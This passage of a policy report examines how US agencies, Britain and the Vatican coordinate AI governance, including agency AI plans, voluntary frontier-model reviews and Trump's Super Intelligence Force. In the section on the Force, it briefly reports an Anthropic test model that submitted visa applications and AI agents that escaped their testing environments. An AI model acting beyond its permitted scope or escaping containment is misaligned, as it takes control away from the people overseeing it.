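| OMB's guidance | November 2020 | March 2024 |
| Time allowed | 180 days | 180 days |
| Template from OMB | Yes | Yes |
| Who had to comply | Agencies that a White House committee was to identify | Most agencies, with some doubt about sub-agencies |
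| Official in charge | The head of the agency | The head of the agency, with a new chief AI officer |
| President when the plans were due | The successor of the one who ordered them | The one who ordered them |
| Published | 5 of 41 agencies, 18 months after the deadline | 30 of 35 large agencies, within a month of the deadline |

A change in measurement does not explain most of this gap. Daniel Ho worked on both studies, and both teams searched public websites in much the same way. The groups of agencies did differ, since the 41 in the earlier study included 19 independent regulators, while the 35 in the later one were all large. But the later study also covered a wider group of 86 agencies, counting each department and its sub-agencies as one. Of these, 55, or 64 percent, had published either a plan or a statement that they didn't use AI covered by the guidance, which is still far above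 12 percent.

The deadlines were the same length, so they don't explain it either. The earlier task wasn't too hard, since an agency that wanted to comply could have done so in an afternoon. The Department of Energy completed its plan for regulating AI by writing "None" in every section.

Naming a chief AI officer may have helped agencies publish a plan, but it didn't ensure that they did. Of the 35 large agencies, 24 fall under the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990, including all the cabinet departments. Nine of the other 11 had publicly named a chief AI officer, but only six of the 11 published a plan or a statement. At least three agencies had an officer but neither document that the researchers could find.

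By contrast, all 24 agencies under the 1990 law published a plan, and 19 did so on time. OMB has more authority over these agencies' finances, which may make them more careful about its deadlines. They also tend to be larger and have more staff for the paperwork, so the comparison can't isolate OMB's influence. Lawrence and colleagues also noticed that, after their early findings came out, nearly all the agencies that posted lists were in this group.

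White House attention explains the evidence better than named officers or deadlines do. OMB issued its guidance on regulating AI 16 months late, two weeks after Trump lost the 2020 election. The agencies' plans were then due in May 2021, under Biden, who had no particular reason to press for them. Biden's own administration wrote the order behind the later plans in October 2023, then issued the guidance and collected the plans in 2024.

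### Agencies that didn't know they had a duty

The earlier mandate had another serious defect. The 2019 order applied to "implementing agencies" with the power to regulate, but the White House committee that was supposed to identify them did not publish a list. Lawrence and colleagues asked a committee member which agencies were on the list and got no answer, so they compiled their own list of 41.

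In December 2023, GAO recommended that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy tell agencies whether they had implementing status under the order. FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI* reported that the office disagreed, arguing that the order required it to help choose the agencies but not to inform them. GAO replied that some agencies had been unsure of their duties because nobody had told them they had any.

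The office may have read the order correctly, but its position made the plans almost impossible to enforce. An agency won't plan for a duty it doesn't know about, and the office could have told the agencies in one email. Outsiders also can't criticise an agency for missing a deadline if they don't know whether the deadline applied.

Unclear orders probably explain part of the low figure from 2022, and White House attention explains much of the rest. The two are hard to separate because a White House that wants results is also more likely to make clear who has to produce them. A lack of staff and money is a weaker explanation for the missing plans, since most chief AI officers had small budgets and another job in 2024 and their agencies published plans anyway. Capacity may matter more for whether an agency carries out its plans.

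### What agencies put in their plans

Publishing a plan doesn't show that an agency changed anything. Wang and colleagues read the 42 plans that agencies had published by October 2024 and found that fewer plans addressed the more practical questions. Thirty-seven mentioned an internal body to govern AI, and 32 described what that body should achieve, but only 14 explained how. Twenty-five agencies reported having internal guidance on generative AI, which produces text or images. Fourteen had safeguards and a way to oversee them, and nine explained how the safeguards worked.

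Some agencies set rules that would affect what staff do every day. The Social Security Administration blocked most employees from using outside generative AI services, to protect sensitive data. The State Department allowed such tools but required a person to review everything they produced. Both agencies might have adopted these rules without a council or an order from the president. The rules also differ considerably, which suggests that agencies were solving the same problem separately.

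Chief AI officers themselves had doubts. Wang and colleagues conclude from the interviews that short deadlines and the focus on risk rules could encourage "compliance theater", in which following the rules replaces leadership. One interviewee thought the council had too little knowledge of AI. The researchers also found no similar forum for lower-level staff, who do much of the work. Officers can agree that every agency needs a safe place to test AI tools, for example, but the engineers who would build them may never speak to their counterparts at other agencies.

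The lists of AI uses grew longer, but their quality did not always improve. GAO counted about 1,200 current and planned uses in 2023, and agencies reported more than 1,700 in 2024, according to the CIO Council, the forum for chief information officers. The rise could reflect more complete reporting, more AI, or both. In February 2024 GAO also found that the Department of Homeland Security had not checked whether everything on its list of cybersecurity uses was really AI, so the list may have included systems that were not.

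### What survived Executive Order 14110

Trump's first action on AI was to revoke Biden's order in January 2025, but most of the system for managing the government's own use of AI survived in some form. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that OMB's new memoranda kept the chief AI officers, the lists of AI uses and the changes to how agencies buy AI.

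| Part of the machinery | After the revocation |
|---|---|
| Chief AI officers | OMB required agencies to have one under new guidance in April 2025 |
| Chief AI Officers Council | OMB had to convene it by July 2025, for five years unless OMB extends it |
| Lists of AI uses | Agencies still have to prepare them every year |
| Plans for following OMB's guidance | Agencies published new ones in 2025 |
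| White House AI Council | Missing from GAO's 2025 list of oversight groups |
| Public list of chief AI officers | No longer on the government's AI website |

Biden's order created the White House AI Council, a separate body of top officials, to coordinate AI policy. According to White House officials, the council met every four to six weeks in its early months. Its job was largely to carry out that order, which is no longer in force, so it had little reason to continue.

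The parts that survived could serve either president's goals. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) compared the two administrations' orders, memoranda and council membership, and found that their objectives differed. Trump's administration wants agencies to adopt AI faster, which the researchers warn may produce uneven results. An officer who coordinates AI within an agency is useful both for speeding up adoption and for managing risk. A statute also required the lists, so Trump could not have abolished them by revoking an order.

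The council became somewhat less open in the transition. FedScoop had to ask agencies and search public information to identify its 2025 members, and could name 17 of roughly two dozen. Appointing an officer does little to show people outside the government who is responsible if they can't find the officer's name.

Some departments were more candid in their new plans. In 2025, the Departments of Transportation and Homeland Security both identified specific barriers to using AI, which neither had done in 2024, according to FedScoop. Transportation concluded that it had plenty of ideas and that its main problem was "structural impediments to execution", including poor access to computing tools, unsuitable data and slow approval procedures.

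### The council in 2026

The council has grown in status since Trump revived it. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "the primary venue for interagency coordination and collaboration on AI adoption", as MeriTalk reported. The plan also assigned OMB a long list of measures to carry out with the council's help, including a programme to lend AI specialists quickly to agencies that need them.

In July 2026 Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, led the Chief AI Officers Council. The council's *About CAIOC* assigned his role to the federal chief information officer, while its *Leadership & Members* assigned it to the federal chief AI officer. The members are agencies' chief AI officers and representatives of the White House science office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Only the large agencies covered by the 1990 law are guaranteed a seat.

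The council survived a change of president, at least formally, though OMB had to set it up again. It is harder to credit the council with a joint decision, because the common rules came from OMB, which could have issued them without it. A lending programme for AI specialists would be better evidence of joint decision-making, because agencies would rarely lend scarce data scientists to one another on their own initiative.

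Turnover among the officers may also limit what the council can do, because it loses members who have learned how other agencies work and has to rebuild relationships between agencies. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* studied 27 former officers in October 2026 and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had, as one would expect when agencies usually add the title to an existing post.

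Agencies also have many other AI requirements to keep track of. In a 2025 report, GAO identified 94 current requirements that applied across the government or affected all of it, drawn from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda. GAO did not assess whether anyone had complied with them. OMB and the White House science office declined to meet with the auditors, although the science office sent written comments.

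The same report lists ten groups that oversee or advise on federal AI, up from seven the year before, though none of the added groups was new. GAO dropped the White House AI Council and added four bodies that already existed in 2024, including the White House science office, which dates from 1976. Neither list includes the Chief AI Officers Council, so the count of ten is incomplete. If the government's auditors can't easily settle how many bodies coordinate AI, a department trying to find the right one will struggle too.

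Agencies' duties were still changing in autumn 2026. GovCIO's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* mentions a September executive order with new requirements. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House unveiled an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry that month. It will be some time before anyone can count what agencies have done in response.

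### Britain's divided centre

Britain began with fewer formal structures for coordination and a different problem, which was that two central departments shared responsibility for the government's use of AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology led on general AI policy, while the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the government, led on the public sector's use of AI.

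The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found in *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) that the Cabinet Office's draft strategy for adopting AI did not make clear which department was responsible overall for delivering it or how the government would pay for it. Departments had started using AI before the government decided who was in charge. In an autumn 2023 survey of 87 public bodies, 37 percent said they already used AI, but only 21 percent had a strategy for it.

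After the July 2024 election, the government dealt with the split by transferring the Cabinet Office's main digital teams to the science department. In January 2025 it combined them in a larger Government Digital Service. This gave one department the lead on both AI policy and the government's own use of AI, which removed the confusion that the auditors had found.

The merger did not give the science department control over other departments. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines how officials spend public money, questioned in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) whether the science department had the authority and resources to make the changes ministers wanted.

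Old computer systems were a large part of the problem. The committee reported that an estimated 28 percent of central government's systems were outdated in 2024, and that 21 of the 72 riskiest had no funding for repairs. Such systems often can't provide the data AI needs in a usable form. Even if the science department writes good guidance on AI for a benefits office, the office can't follow much of it until somebody pays for a new database.

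Britain also had trouble getting departments to publish their uses of AI. In February 2024 the government announced that departments would have to record certain algorithmic tools in a public register, mainly those that deal directly with the public or strongly influence decisions about people. By January 2025, almost a year later, the register had only 33 records for the whole of government. This looks a lot like the American result of 2022, when agencies had a duty to publish and few people were checking. The 1,700 entries in the American lists are not a fair comparison, because those lists cover many more kinds of AI.

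In the United States, OMB now writes the instructions on AI, convenes the council and reviews every department's budget. In Britain, the science department now writes the guidance but the Treasury controls the money, so the science department needs the Treasury's help when another department has a good reason to wait. Even with OMB reviewing budgets, the US Department of Commerce described AI governance as "broadly unfunded" in its 2024 plan.

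## Dividing oversight of frontier models among US agencies

By October 2026, the Commerce Department was managing the government's voluntary reviews of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. This was a much harder job than governing its own use of AI, for which it had been short of money in 2024. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the government had already used the reviews for top models at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Under Executive Order 14409, which divided AI cybersecurity work among several agencies in June 2026, three other bodies were to design the reviews and only had to consult Commerce.

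### An AI czar with two powers

In December 2024, Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his first AI czar to coordinate policy on AI and cryptocurrency. The post needed no Senate confirmation. Sacks held it as a special government employee, a status for temporary staff who work at most 130 days in a year.

Sacks could convene meetings and had access to the president, two of the six powers a coordinator can hold. Those were enough to produce an AI action plan. Trump told Sacks and two other White House advisers to write it in January 2025, and the White House published it in July. Carrying it out was up to OMB and the departments, none of which Sacks ran.

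When Trump divided up the cybersecurity work in June 2026, he told agencies to consult the National Cyber Director, his science adviser and his national security adviser on various tasks, but he gave an AI czar no role. By October, *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) called Sacks the "former AI czar". Sacks still had a platform because he and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Its members include Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team*.

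### Nine tasks and no new money

The table sets out the June order's tasks, using the text in the Federal Register.

| Task | Who leads | Whom the lead must involve | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | Nobody named | 2 July |
| Defend the Pentagon's own systems | Secretary of Defense | Nobody named | 2 July |
| Issue directives to defend civilian agencies, and widen access to defensive tools | CISA | OMB, the national security adviser, the National Cyber Director | 2 July |
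| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | The National Cyber Director, the NSA, CISA | 2 July |
| Look for grant money for AI that finds flaws | OMB | The National Cyber Director, CISA | 2 July |
| Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | Nobody named | 1 August |
| Build a classified benchmark of hacking ability | Treasury, the NSA and CISA; the head of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, Commerce | 1 August |
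| Design a voluntary review of new models | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, Commerce | 1 August |
| Prosecute criminals who hack with AI | Attorney General | Nobody named | None |

None of the nine tasks came with new money. One required OMB to find out whether existing grant programmes had funds it could direct towards AI that detects flaws. Treasury, which had not asked Congress for money for the clearinghouse, would have to take staff and funds from its other work.

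The Congressional Research Service also found the roles unclear, and its own list of the tasks shows how easily they are confused. The list includes the voluntary review framework twice, led once by the NSA and once by Treasury, although the order describes only one.

Three of the nine tasks require only that somebody "prioritize" something. The Defense Department, for instance, had 30 days to prioritise defending its computers by taking "appropriate and expeditious action", a requirement so vague that the deadline seems hard to miss.

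The duties to consult are weak too. Treasury has to ask for CISA's advice on the clearinghouse but doesn't have to respond to it in writing, whereas the EPA must respond in writing when the Agriculture Secretary comments on a pesticide rule. The order doesn't change any department's legal powers, and nobody can enforce it in court.

The arrangement for the model reviews is better designed. Treasury, the NSA and CISA draft together, and a few other offices check the result. A similar mixture did best in Scharpf and Mohr's simulation. Trump also prevented one likely fight by letting the head of the NSA decide which models cross the threshold. But he named nobody to settle disagreements over the review framework. If Treasury wanted short reviews and the NSA wanted long ones, they would have to take the dispute to the White House.

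### How a review works

A model that reaches the hacking threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building will qualify. If it does, they can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners, who can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

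The 30 days are a maximum and come before the release to partners, which may come some time before the public release. A developer can also decline the whole procedure. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licences, permits or clearance for new models.

According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), this could leave gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. The criteria are narrow, since the threshold measures only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. CRS also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems gives attackers a new target.

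The word "voluntary" needs some qualification, because the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the same source. Other developers know this, so they may volunteer for a review to avoid a suspension, or they may become less willing to show the government what a model can do. A few reviews can't show which reaction is more common. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider the effect on companies' compliance.

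### Which deadlines the agencies met

The agencies had slightly more warning than the dates suggest, because Politico had published a nearly identical draft of the order on 22 May (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*).

The clearinghouse was due on 2 July, and by mid-August CISA and Treasury had launched Gold Eagle, its tool for sorting reports of flaws. The agencies may have formed the clearinghouse on time and taken six weeks to get the tool running, or they may have started late. Either would be fast for a group of agencies with no new funding.

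The benchmark was due on 1 August. Because it is classified, the public has little way to tell whether the agencies finished it on time or whether it is a good test.

The review framework was due the same day. In early October, Curi described it as an existing process, so the agencies were at most about two months late. She also reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had privately encouraged some oversight, including through these reviews. As with agencies' AI plans, White House attention may have mattered more than the deadline.

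### How Commerce came to run the reviews

Neither the order nor Curi's account explains how Commerce came to manage a process that Treasury, the NSA and CISA were supposed to design. The three may have designed the process and then handed the reviews over to Commerce.

The most likely reason is that Commerce was already doing similar work. Its standards institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. A department with such agreements can begin testing much sooner than one that has to negotiate them. Companies may also feel more comfortable giving an unreleased model to a standards institute than to an agency whose job involves breaking into computers. If this explanation is right, it supports Wilson's view that agencies do best with work their staff already regard as their own.

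It is also harder to credit the order with the reviews because Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to something similar before Trump signed it. The main change may be that Google has joined them. The older agreements didn't cover every frontier company or require anyone to publish the test results. To pass the second test of coordination, the new process would have to lead an agency to do something it would not have done under the old agreements, such as warning banks about a model before its release.

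By November, responsibilities had become less clear again. Officials at Commerce's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

This may help the centre get decisions faster, and it lets the testers raise an urgent danger without going through several layers of Commerce officials. But the Commerce Secretary is still responsible for the centre and could have to explain to Congress a decision that a White House aide made. Senator Hollings made the same complaint about food stamps in 1971.

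The larger problem is that a favourable test result is less credible if a White House official who wants the model released quickly can call the person testing it, even if the official never does.

### A force with four leaders

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate all this. Its name follows a September order for the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", although the legal definition stays the same for now, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Trump told the force to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in the technology and protect Americans' interests. It also handles the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

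The early reports disagreed about who was in charge. Ruberry wrote that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), would head the force. Curi called Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, a co-chair. Trump's announcement had named all three to a four-person leadership team with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

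The force adopted its charter on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), an account of that meeting, confirms that Clayton is the chair and Michael is "a vice chair". That wording suggests there is at least one other vice chair, so Ferguson and Kupor probably hold that title too, and "co-chair" was probably a loose description.

Clayton is a lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. He had become intelligence director only two months earlier, on 3 August, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that he "effectively becomes the administration's AI czar", as quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). The force's other members include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries,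 and Sacks. It reports to Trump and Wiles.

The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to determine what the federal government should be responsible for. The period began when the force adopted its charter, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), so it ends on 12 February 2027. The force has no statutory basis and no budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

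### What the force has started

At its first official meeting, the force agreed to ask the science advisers' council for a report on AI risk. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". According to the White House, the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

Clayton and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, were to run a working group on the White House accord, a one-page pledge that Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed in September. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but didn't sign. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it includes no penalties or timetable. Clayton has since taken over Cairncross's post, so he holds both offices that were supposed to share this work.

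Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week the force's four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They did not explain in that statement what they would do in response, and the force has no power of its own to fine anyone.

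Kupor's first job is to collect views from the energy, manufacturing, security and financial services industries. He told Curi that AI regulation might end up divided among federal agencies, though it was too early to know.

### Members who disagree about the goal

The force has to reconcile officials who want different things. Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael are wary of slowing model development and of new regulation that would reduce competition among the leading companies. The worry about competition is reasonable even for someone who takes the risks seriously, because a rule that costs every developer the same amount is easier for a rich company to bear than for a new rival.

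This conflict is mostly about policy rather than turf. If Bessent ran the Pentagon's research office and Michael ran the Treasury, they would probably still disagree about how much oversight AI companies need. The usual remedies for turf disputes, such as sharing credit or adding joint work to performance standards, would therefore do little. Trump has to decide between them, because no one else can.

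Wiles has an advantage in such a dispute because the force reports to her as well as to Trump. The officials who are wary of regulation have an advantage earlier because they control some of the drafting, and the German working groups showed how much can be decided in a first draft. Michael designs the incident reporting system. Sacks co-chairs the council that will write the risk report and also sits on the force that will receive it.

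The council's membership creates another problem. Zuckerberg's company builds frontier models, and Huang's sells the chips they run on. Both men know the subject well, and a report on accountability by people who had never trained a model might be useless. But the force has asked a panel that includes two chief executives how far the government should control their industry. The other departments could reduce the risk of bias by writing their own assessments before they see the council's.

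Ferguson's role is also awkward, but for a different reason. His commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments, while the force he helps to lead wants companies to report such incidents promptly. A company's lawyers might advise it to tell the force as little as possible, in case the information reaches the investigators. Or the investigation may persuade companies that hiding an incident is riskier than reporting it. Clear rules on what the commission can do with a report would help, because without them companies will probably assume that it would use their reports against them.

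Kupor defends the absence of new rules by arguing that AI is changing too quickly and that rules based on current knowledge would have unintended consequences. This is a good argument against writing detailed technical limits into a statute, but a weaker one against giving one agency a permanent duty to collect incident reports, because the agency could update the reporting form whenever the technology changed.

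He and other officials also see independent audits and direct reports to company boards as a substitute for some traditional oversight, because both can have serious consequences under securities law. Directors who receive a written warning can't easily claim ignorance later. But securities law mainly protects investors, so it works best when a danger to the public also threatens the share price. If a model helps criminals, most of the harm might fall on the public instead.

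### What access to the president can achieve

The strongest argument for the force is that its members can get decisions made. Several hold cabinet rank or run their own agencies, and they report to the president and his chief of staff. When Treasury and the NSA disagree about reviews, they can now take the dispute to the force. The June order provided no such forum. The deadline also makes it harder to postpone the argument indefinitely.

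Past task forces suggest that the Super Intelligence Force will probably deliver its report roughly on time, as Obama's carbon capture group did in 2010. Changing what departments do afterwards is much harder. The force has no formal powers. Klain had none either when he coordinated the Ebola response, but he had a narrow task, a shared goal and new money, all of which the force lacks.

The force can call meetings and go to the president, which is about what Sacks could do as czar. It can't review a department's budget, move money or block a decision. Curi reported that officials expect Clayton to bring cohesion to the group, much as he does with the intelligence agencies. But he has legal powers over the intelligence agencies' money that he lacks over Treasury and Commerce.

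Clayton and Michael also represent some of the agencies most eager to buy AI. Three days after signing the June order, Trump directed national security agencies in a memorandum to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An intelligence director who needs access to a new model has a reason not to offend the company that sells it. Rival agencies similarly doubted the FBI director's neutrality when he became their coordinator in 1993. But intelligence agencies also want models that work, and they have good reasons to worry about ones that behave unpredictably.

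The four leaders may also be short of time. All have demanding jobs, and Clayton has had two besides the force since November. He is also trying to bring back some of the staff that his predecessor cut. Agencies whose chief AI officers had other jobs still published plans, but that takes much less of a leader's attention than settling a dispute between cabinet secretaries. The principals will probably attend a few meetings and leave the bargaining to their deputies, who have less authority to make concessions.

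The design is well suited to producing advice but not to making departments follow it. The force could partly make up for this by using its access to Trump, while he is still interested, to attach its results to an agency that will outlast it. The incident reporting system is the obvious candidate. Before February, the force could ask him to choose an agency to run it permanently, request money for it in the next budget and require that agency to share reports with the others within a few days. Browner did something similar with the car standards.

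Dividing regulation among agencies, the outcome Kupor mentioned, makes some sense because each agency knows its own industry. But without a duty to share information, agencies could miss faults that recur across industries, and the result could lack priorities, as the German climate plan did.

### What February can settle

On 5 December the force had 69 days left. Outsiders cannot yet know whether the report will propose rules or whether Trump will accept the force's advice. They also cannot know whether he will extend the force or let it close, and an extension alone would be weak evidence of success.

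A better sign would be a decision that a member had resisted. The force would probably have changed something if Michael's reporting system became compulsory, or if Bessent gave up part of the clearinghouse to another department. If the report mostly describes the clearinghouse and the model reviews, the force will be taking credit for work that agencies began before it existed.

The model reviews will be harder to judge because much about them is secret. A developer might delay a release after a review and call it an ordinary business decision, or it might ignore the testers' advice, and the public would hear about neither. Commerce could publish each year how many models it reviewed and how many developers changed something as a result. That would reveal no technical secrets, and it would give Congress a way to tell whether the 30 days are doing any good.

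## The Vatican's AI commission and coordination in churches

The American force depends on a president who shares power with Congress and the courts. A pope, by contrast, can overrule any of his departments and answers to no legislature, so the Vatican is a good test of whether authority at the top is enough to make departments work together.

### Equal departments under one pope

The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church, and its administration is called the Roman Curia. The Curia's current constitution, Pope Francis's *Praedicate Evangelium* (2022), establishes 16 departments called dicasteries, including one for doctrine and one for schools and universities. The pope appoints a prefect to run each dicastery, normally for five years. The Curia also includes the Secretariat of State, which assists the pope most closely and conducts his diplomacy.

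All these institutions are "juridically equal", so one prefect can't give orders to another. Each also acts in the pope's name and reports to him regularly. A prefect can therefore ask him to approve a project with no other department present, and the pope may not realise which other departments it affects.

The constitution offers some remedies. A department preparing a general document must send it to the others concerned for comments before the pope sees it, much like negative coordination in the German ministries. Two offices can do more than comment. The doctrine dicastery judges other departments' texts on faith and morals before publication, and the Secretariat of State must approve statements on relations with states. If departments disagree about which of them is responsible for a matter, the Church's supreme tribunal decides, unless the pope arranges otherwise. The tribunal is of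 little use for AI, because several departments are rightly responsible for part of the problem.

The Secretariat of State coordinates the Curia's departments on the pope's instructions, under the Holy See's general regulations for the Curia, the *Regolamento Generale della Curia Romana* (2025). But the Curia's constitution tells it to foster cooperation among them "without prejudice to their autonomy". The Secretariat also lost its administrative duties under Francis, although the National Catholic Register's *What the Vatican’s New Curia Rules Change* concludes that it is still the Curia's central coordinator.

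A pope can settle any dispute that reaches him, but most questions about AI, such as which translation tool an office may use for confidential letters, are too minor to reach him.

### The seven members

Pope Leo XIV approved the Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence on 3 May 2026, in an audience with Cardinal Michael Czerny, then prefect of the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, whose work includes migration and health care. Czerny recorded the terms in a rescript, a written account of what the pope had granted (*Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi*, 2026). The Vatican published it on 16 May, nine days before Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which is about AI.

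The commission has seven members. Four are the dicasteries for human development, doctrine, culture and education, and communication. The other three are the Pontifical Academies for Life, of Sciences and of Social Sciences. The head of each institution chooses its representative, and the pope must approve any change to the list. The Secretariat of State, the Secretariat for the Economy and the Governorate, which runs Vatican City State, take part as observers, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV*.

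Article 28 of the constitution, which requires departments to examine shared matters together, is the commission's legal basis. Under its fifth paragraph, when a matter needs "mutual and frequent consultation", the prefect whose department first dealt with it may set up a special commission if the pope agrees. Formally, Czerny created the commission and Leo approved it, whereas the president himself announced the American force. The Vatican commission may benefit from having a first coordinator who wanted the job.

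Departments had already worked together on AI in January 2025, when the dicasteries for doctrine and for culture and education published a joint note comparing artificial and human intelligence (de Carvalho, 2026, *Pope approves creation of interdicasterial commission on artificial intelligence*). They evidently didn't need a commission to write a statement of principle. Setting common rules for how the whole Curia uses AI is harder, because the rules could require offices to change what they do.

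The development dicastery coordinates the commission for one year, "renewable if necessary". The pope then gives the role to one of the participating institutions, again for a year. The rescript mentions renewal only for the first term, though de Carvalho describes every term as renewable. The pope could presumably extend a later term too.

### Sharing information is not deciding

The coordinating institution's task is to "facilitate collaboration and the exchange of information" about members' AI projects, "including policies on its use within the Holy See". In the rescript, policies are only one of the subjects on which members exchange information, and the Italian original, which Czerny also signed, has the same meaning. Gioino (2026), in *Pope Leo launches an AI commission*, overstated the mandate by writing that it included setting those policies.

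The founding text therefore grants the power to share information but not to make decisions. Even the power to share is weak, because the coordinator must make sharing easier but can't require a member to hand over a document. Others make the decisions that matter most for AI.

| Decision | Who makes it | That body's place on the AI commission |
|---|---|---|
| A law on AI for the whole Curia | The pope | None; he approves its membership and picks the coordinator |
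| Whether a text on AI agrees with Catholic teaching | Doctrine dicastery | Member |
| Whether to approve a statement on AI that affects relations with states | Secretariat of State | Observer |
| Purchasing guidelines, which could cover AI tools | Secretariat for the Economy | Observer |
| A law on AI in Vatican City State | The State's legislature | None; the Governorate is an observer |

Although it only observes, the Secretariat for the Economy may be the most useful of these to a commission that wants offices to change what they do. It writes the Curia's purchasing policies and arranges for suitable information technology, so it can limit which tools offices use.

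The commission might be able to do slightly more than the rescript mentions. Under the Curia's regulations, commissions like this one follow the ordinary rules for meetings between departments, unless the founding text provides otherwise. When department heads meet, they can vote on proposals and take the result to the pope. When their deputies meet, the proposals go back to the heads, who decide what to do. More junior officials meet only to take a first look at a question and exchange information.

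The rescript sets no minimum rank for the representatives and doesn't mention voting, so much may depend on whom each institution sends. A prefect who wants to keep the commission weak could send a junior official, as American departments can do to evade a czar.

### The rules of Vatican City State

Vatican City State, the territory that gives the Holy See a secure base in Rome, has its own government and had AI rules before the Curia had an AI commission. Its legislature decreed the rules on 16 December 2024, and they took effect on 1 January 2025 (Tridente, 2025, *Vatican also has guidelines on artificial intelligence*). They require people to disclose AI-generated content and ban AI that conflicts with the Church's mission.

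The State also has its own AI commission. The Catholic Spirit's *Vatican City State puts AI guidelines in place* describes a five-person body, led by the Governorate's secretary-general, that oversees AI within the State. Its members include officials from the legal office and from the directorates for computer systems and security, and its main tasks include drafting laws and regulations, according to Vatican City State's *Appointment of members of the Commission on Artificial Intelligence*.

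The State's commission is much closer to decision-making power than the interdicasterial commission. Its members work for one administration, and a legislature can pass what they draft. The representatives on the interdicasterial commission work for seven institutions, and only the pope can turn their conclusions into law.

The rescript doesn't mention the State's rules or put either commission above the other. The Governorate's seat as an observer is the main link between them. They will probably need it, because the Holy See's communication dicastery has to follow the relevant legislation when it uses the State's network. A tool that suits the Curia's journalists could therefore break the network's rules. The quickest way to get common rules for the Curia might be to adapt the State's and ask the pope to approve them.

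### The first six months

The commission met for the first time on 17 June. According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026), members described their work on AI and agreed that the commission should help the Holy See's institutions coordinate and should also support AI initiatives more widely. They had not yet decided how they would work. The first steps "could include" a survey of existing projects and guidelines on using AI within the Holy See.

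Thirteen days later, Leo appointed Sister Alessandra Smerilli to succeed Czerny as prefect, as O'Connell (2026) reported in *Pope Leo appoints Italian sister to top Vatican post*. Smerilli asked Czerny to keep coordinating the commission. He has also spoken for it in public, including at a European forum on AI in November. El Pregonero's account of the forum, *La IA debe ser un instrumento para lograr el bien común* (2026), described him as the commission's president, a post the rescript doesn't create.

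In an interview published on 6 December, Czerny said the commission was just getting started. It meets about once a month and is planning a website, according to InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026). He hopes to propose guidelines for the Curia and local churches so that priests, administrators and ordinary Catholics use AI well.

The commission has announced no joint decisions, and there is no public sign that it has changed how any department uses AI. That is unsurprising after six months. The German immigration group also had no strategy after a similar period. The change of prefect barely tested the commission's continuity, because the same man stayed in charge of it.

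The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope creates group to study artificial intelligence* (2026) called the commission an "in-house study group", which is still a fair description, although its ambitions have grown. In June the members talked about guidelines for the Holy See, and by December Czerny wanted to help dioceses around the world, though the commission had no more power than before. Bishops govern their own dioceses and could ignore the advice, but many may welcome it, because a small diocese with no lawyer or computer specialist would probably rather adapt a text from Rome than write its own.

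### What Cardinal Pell could compel

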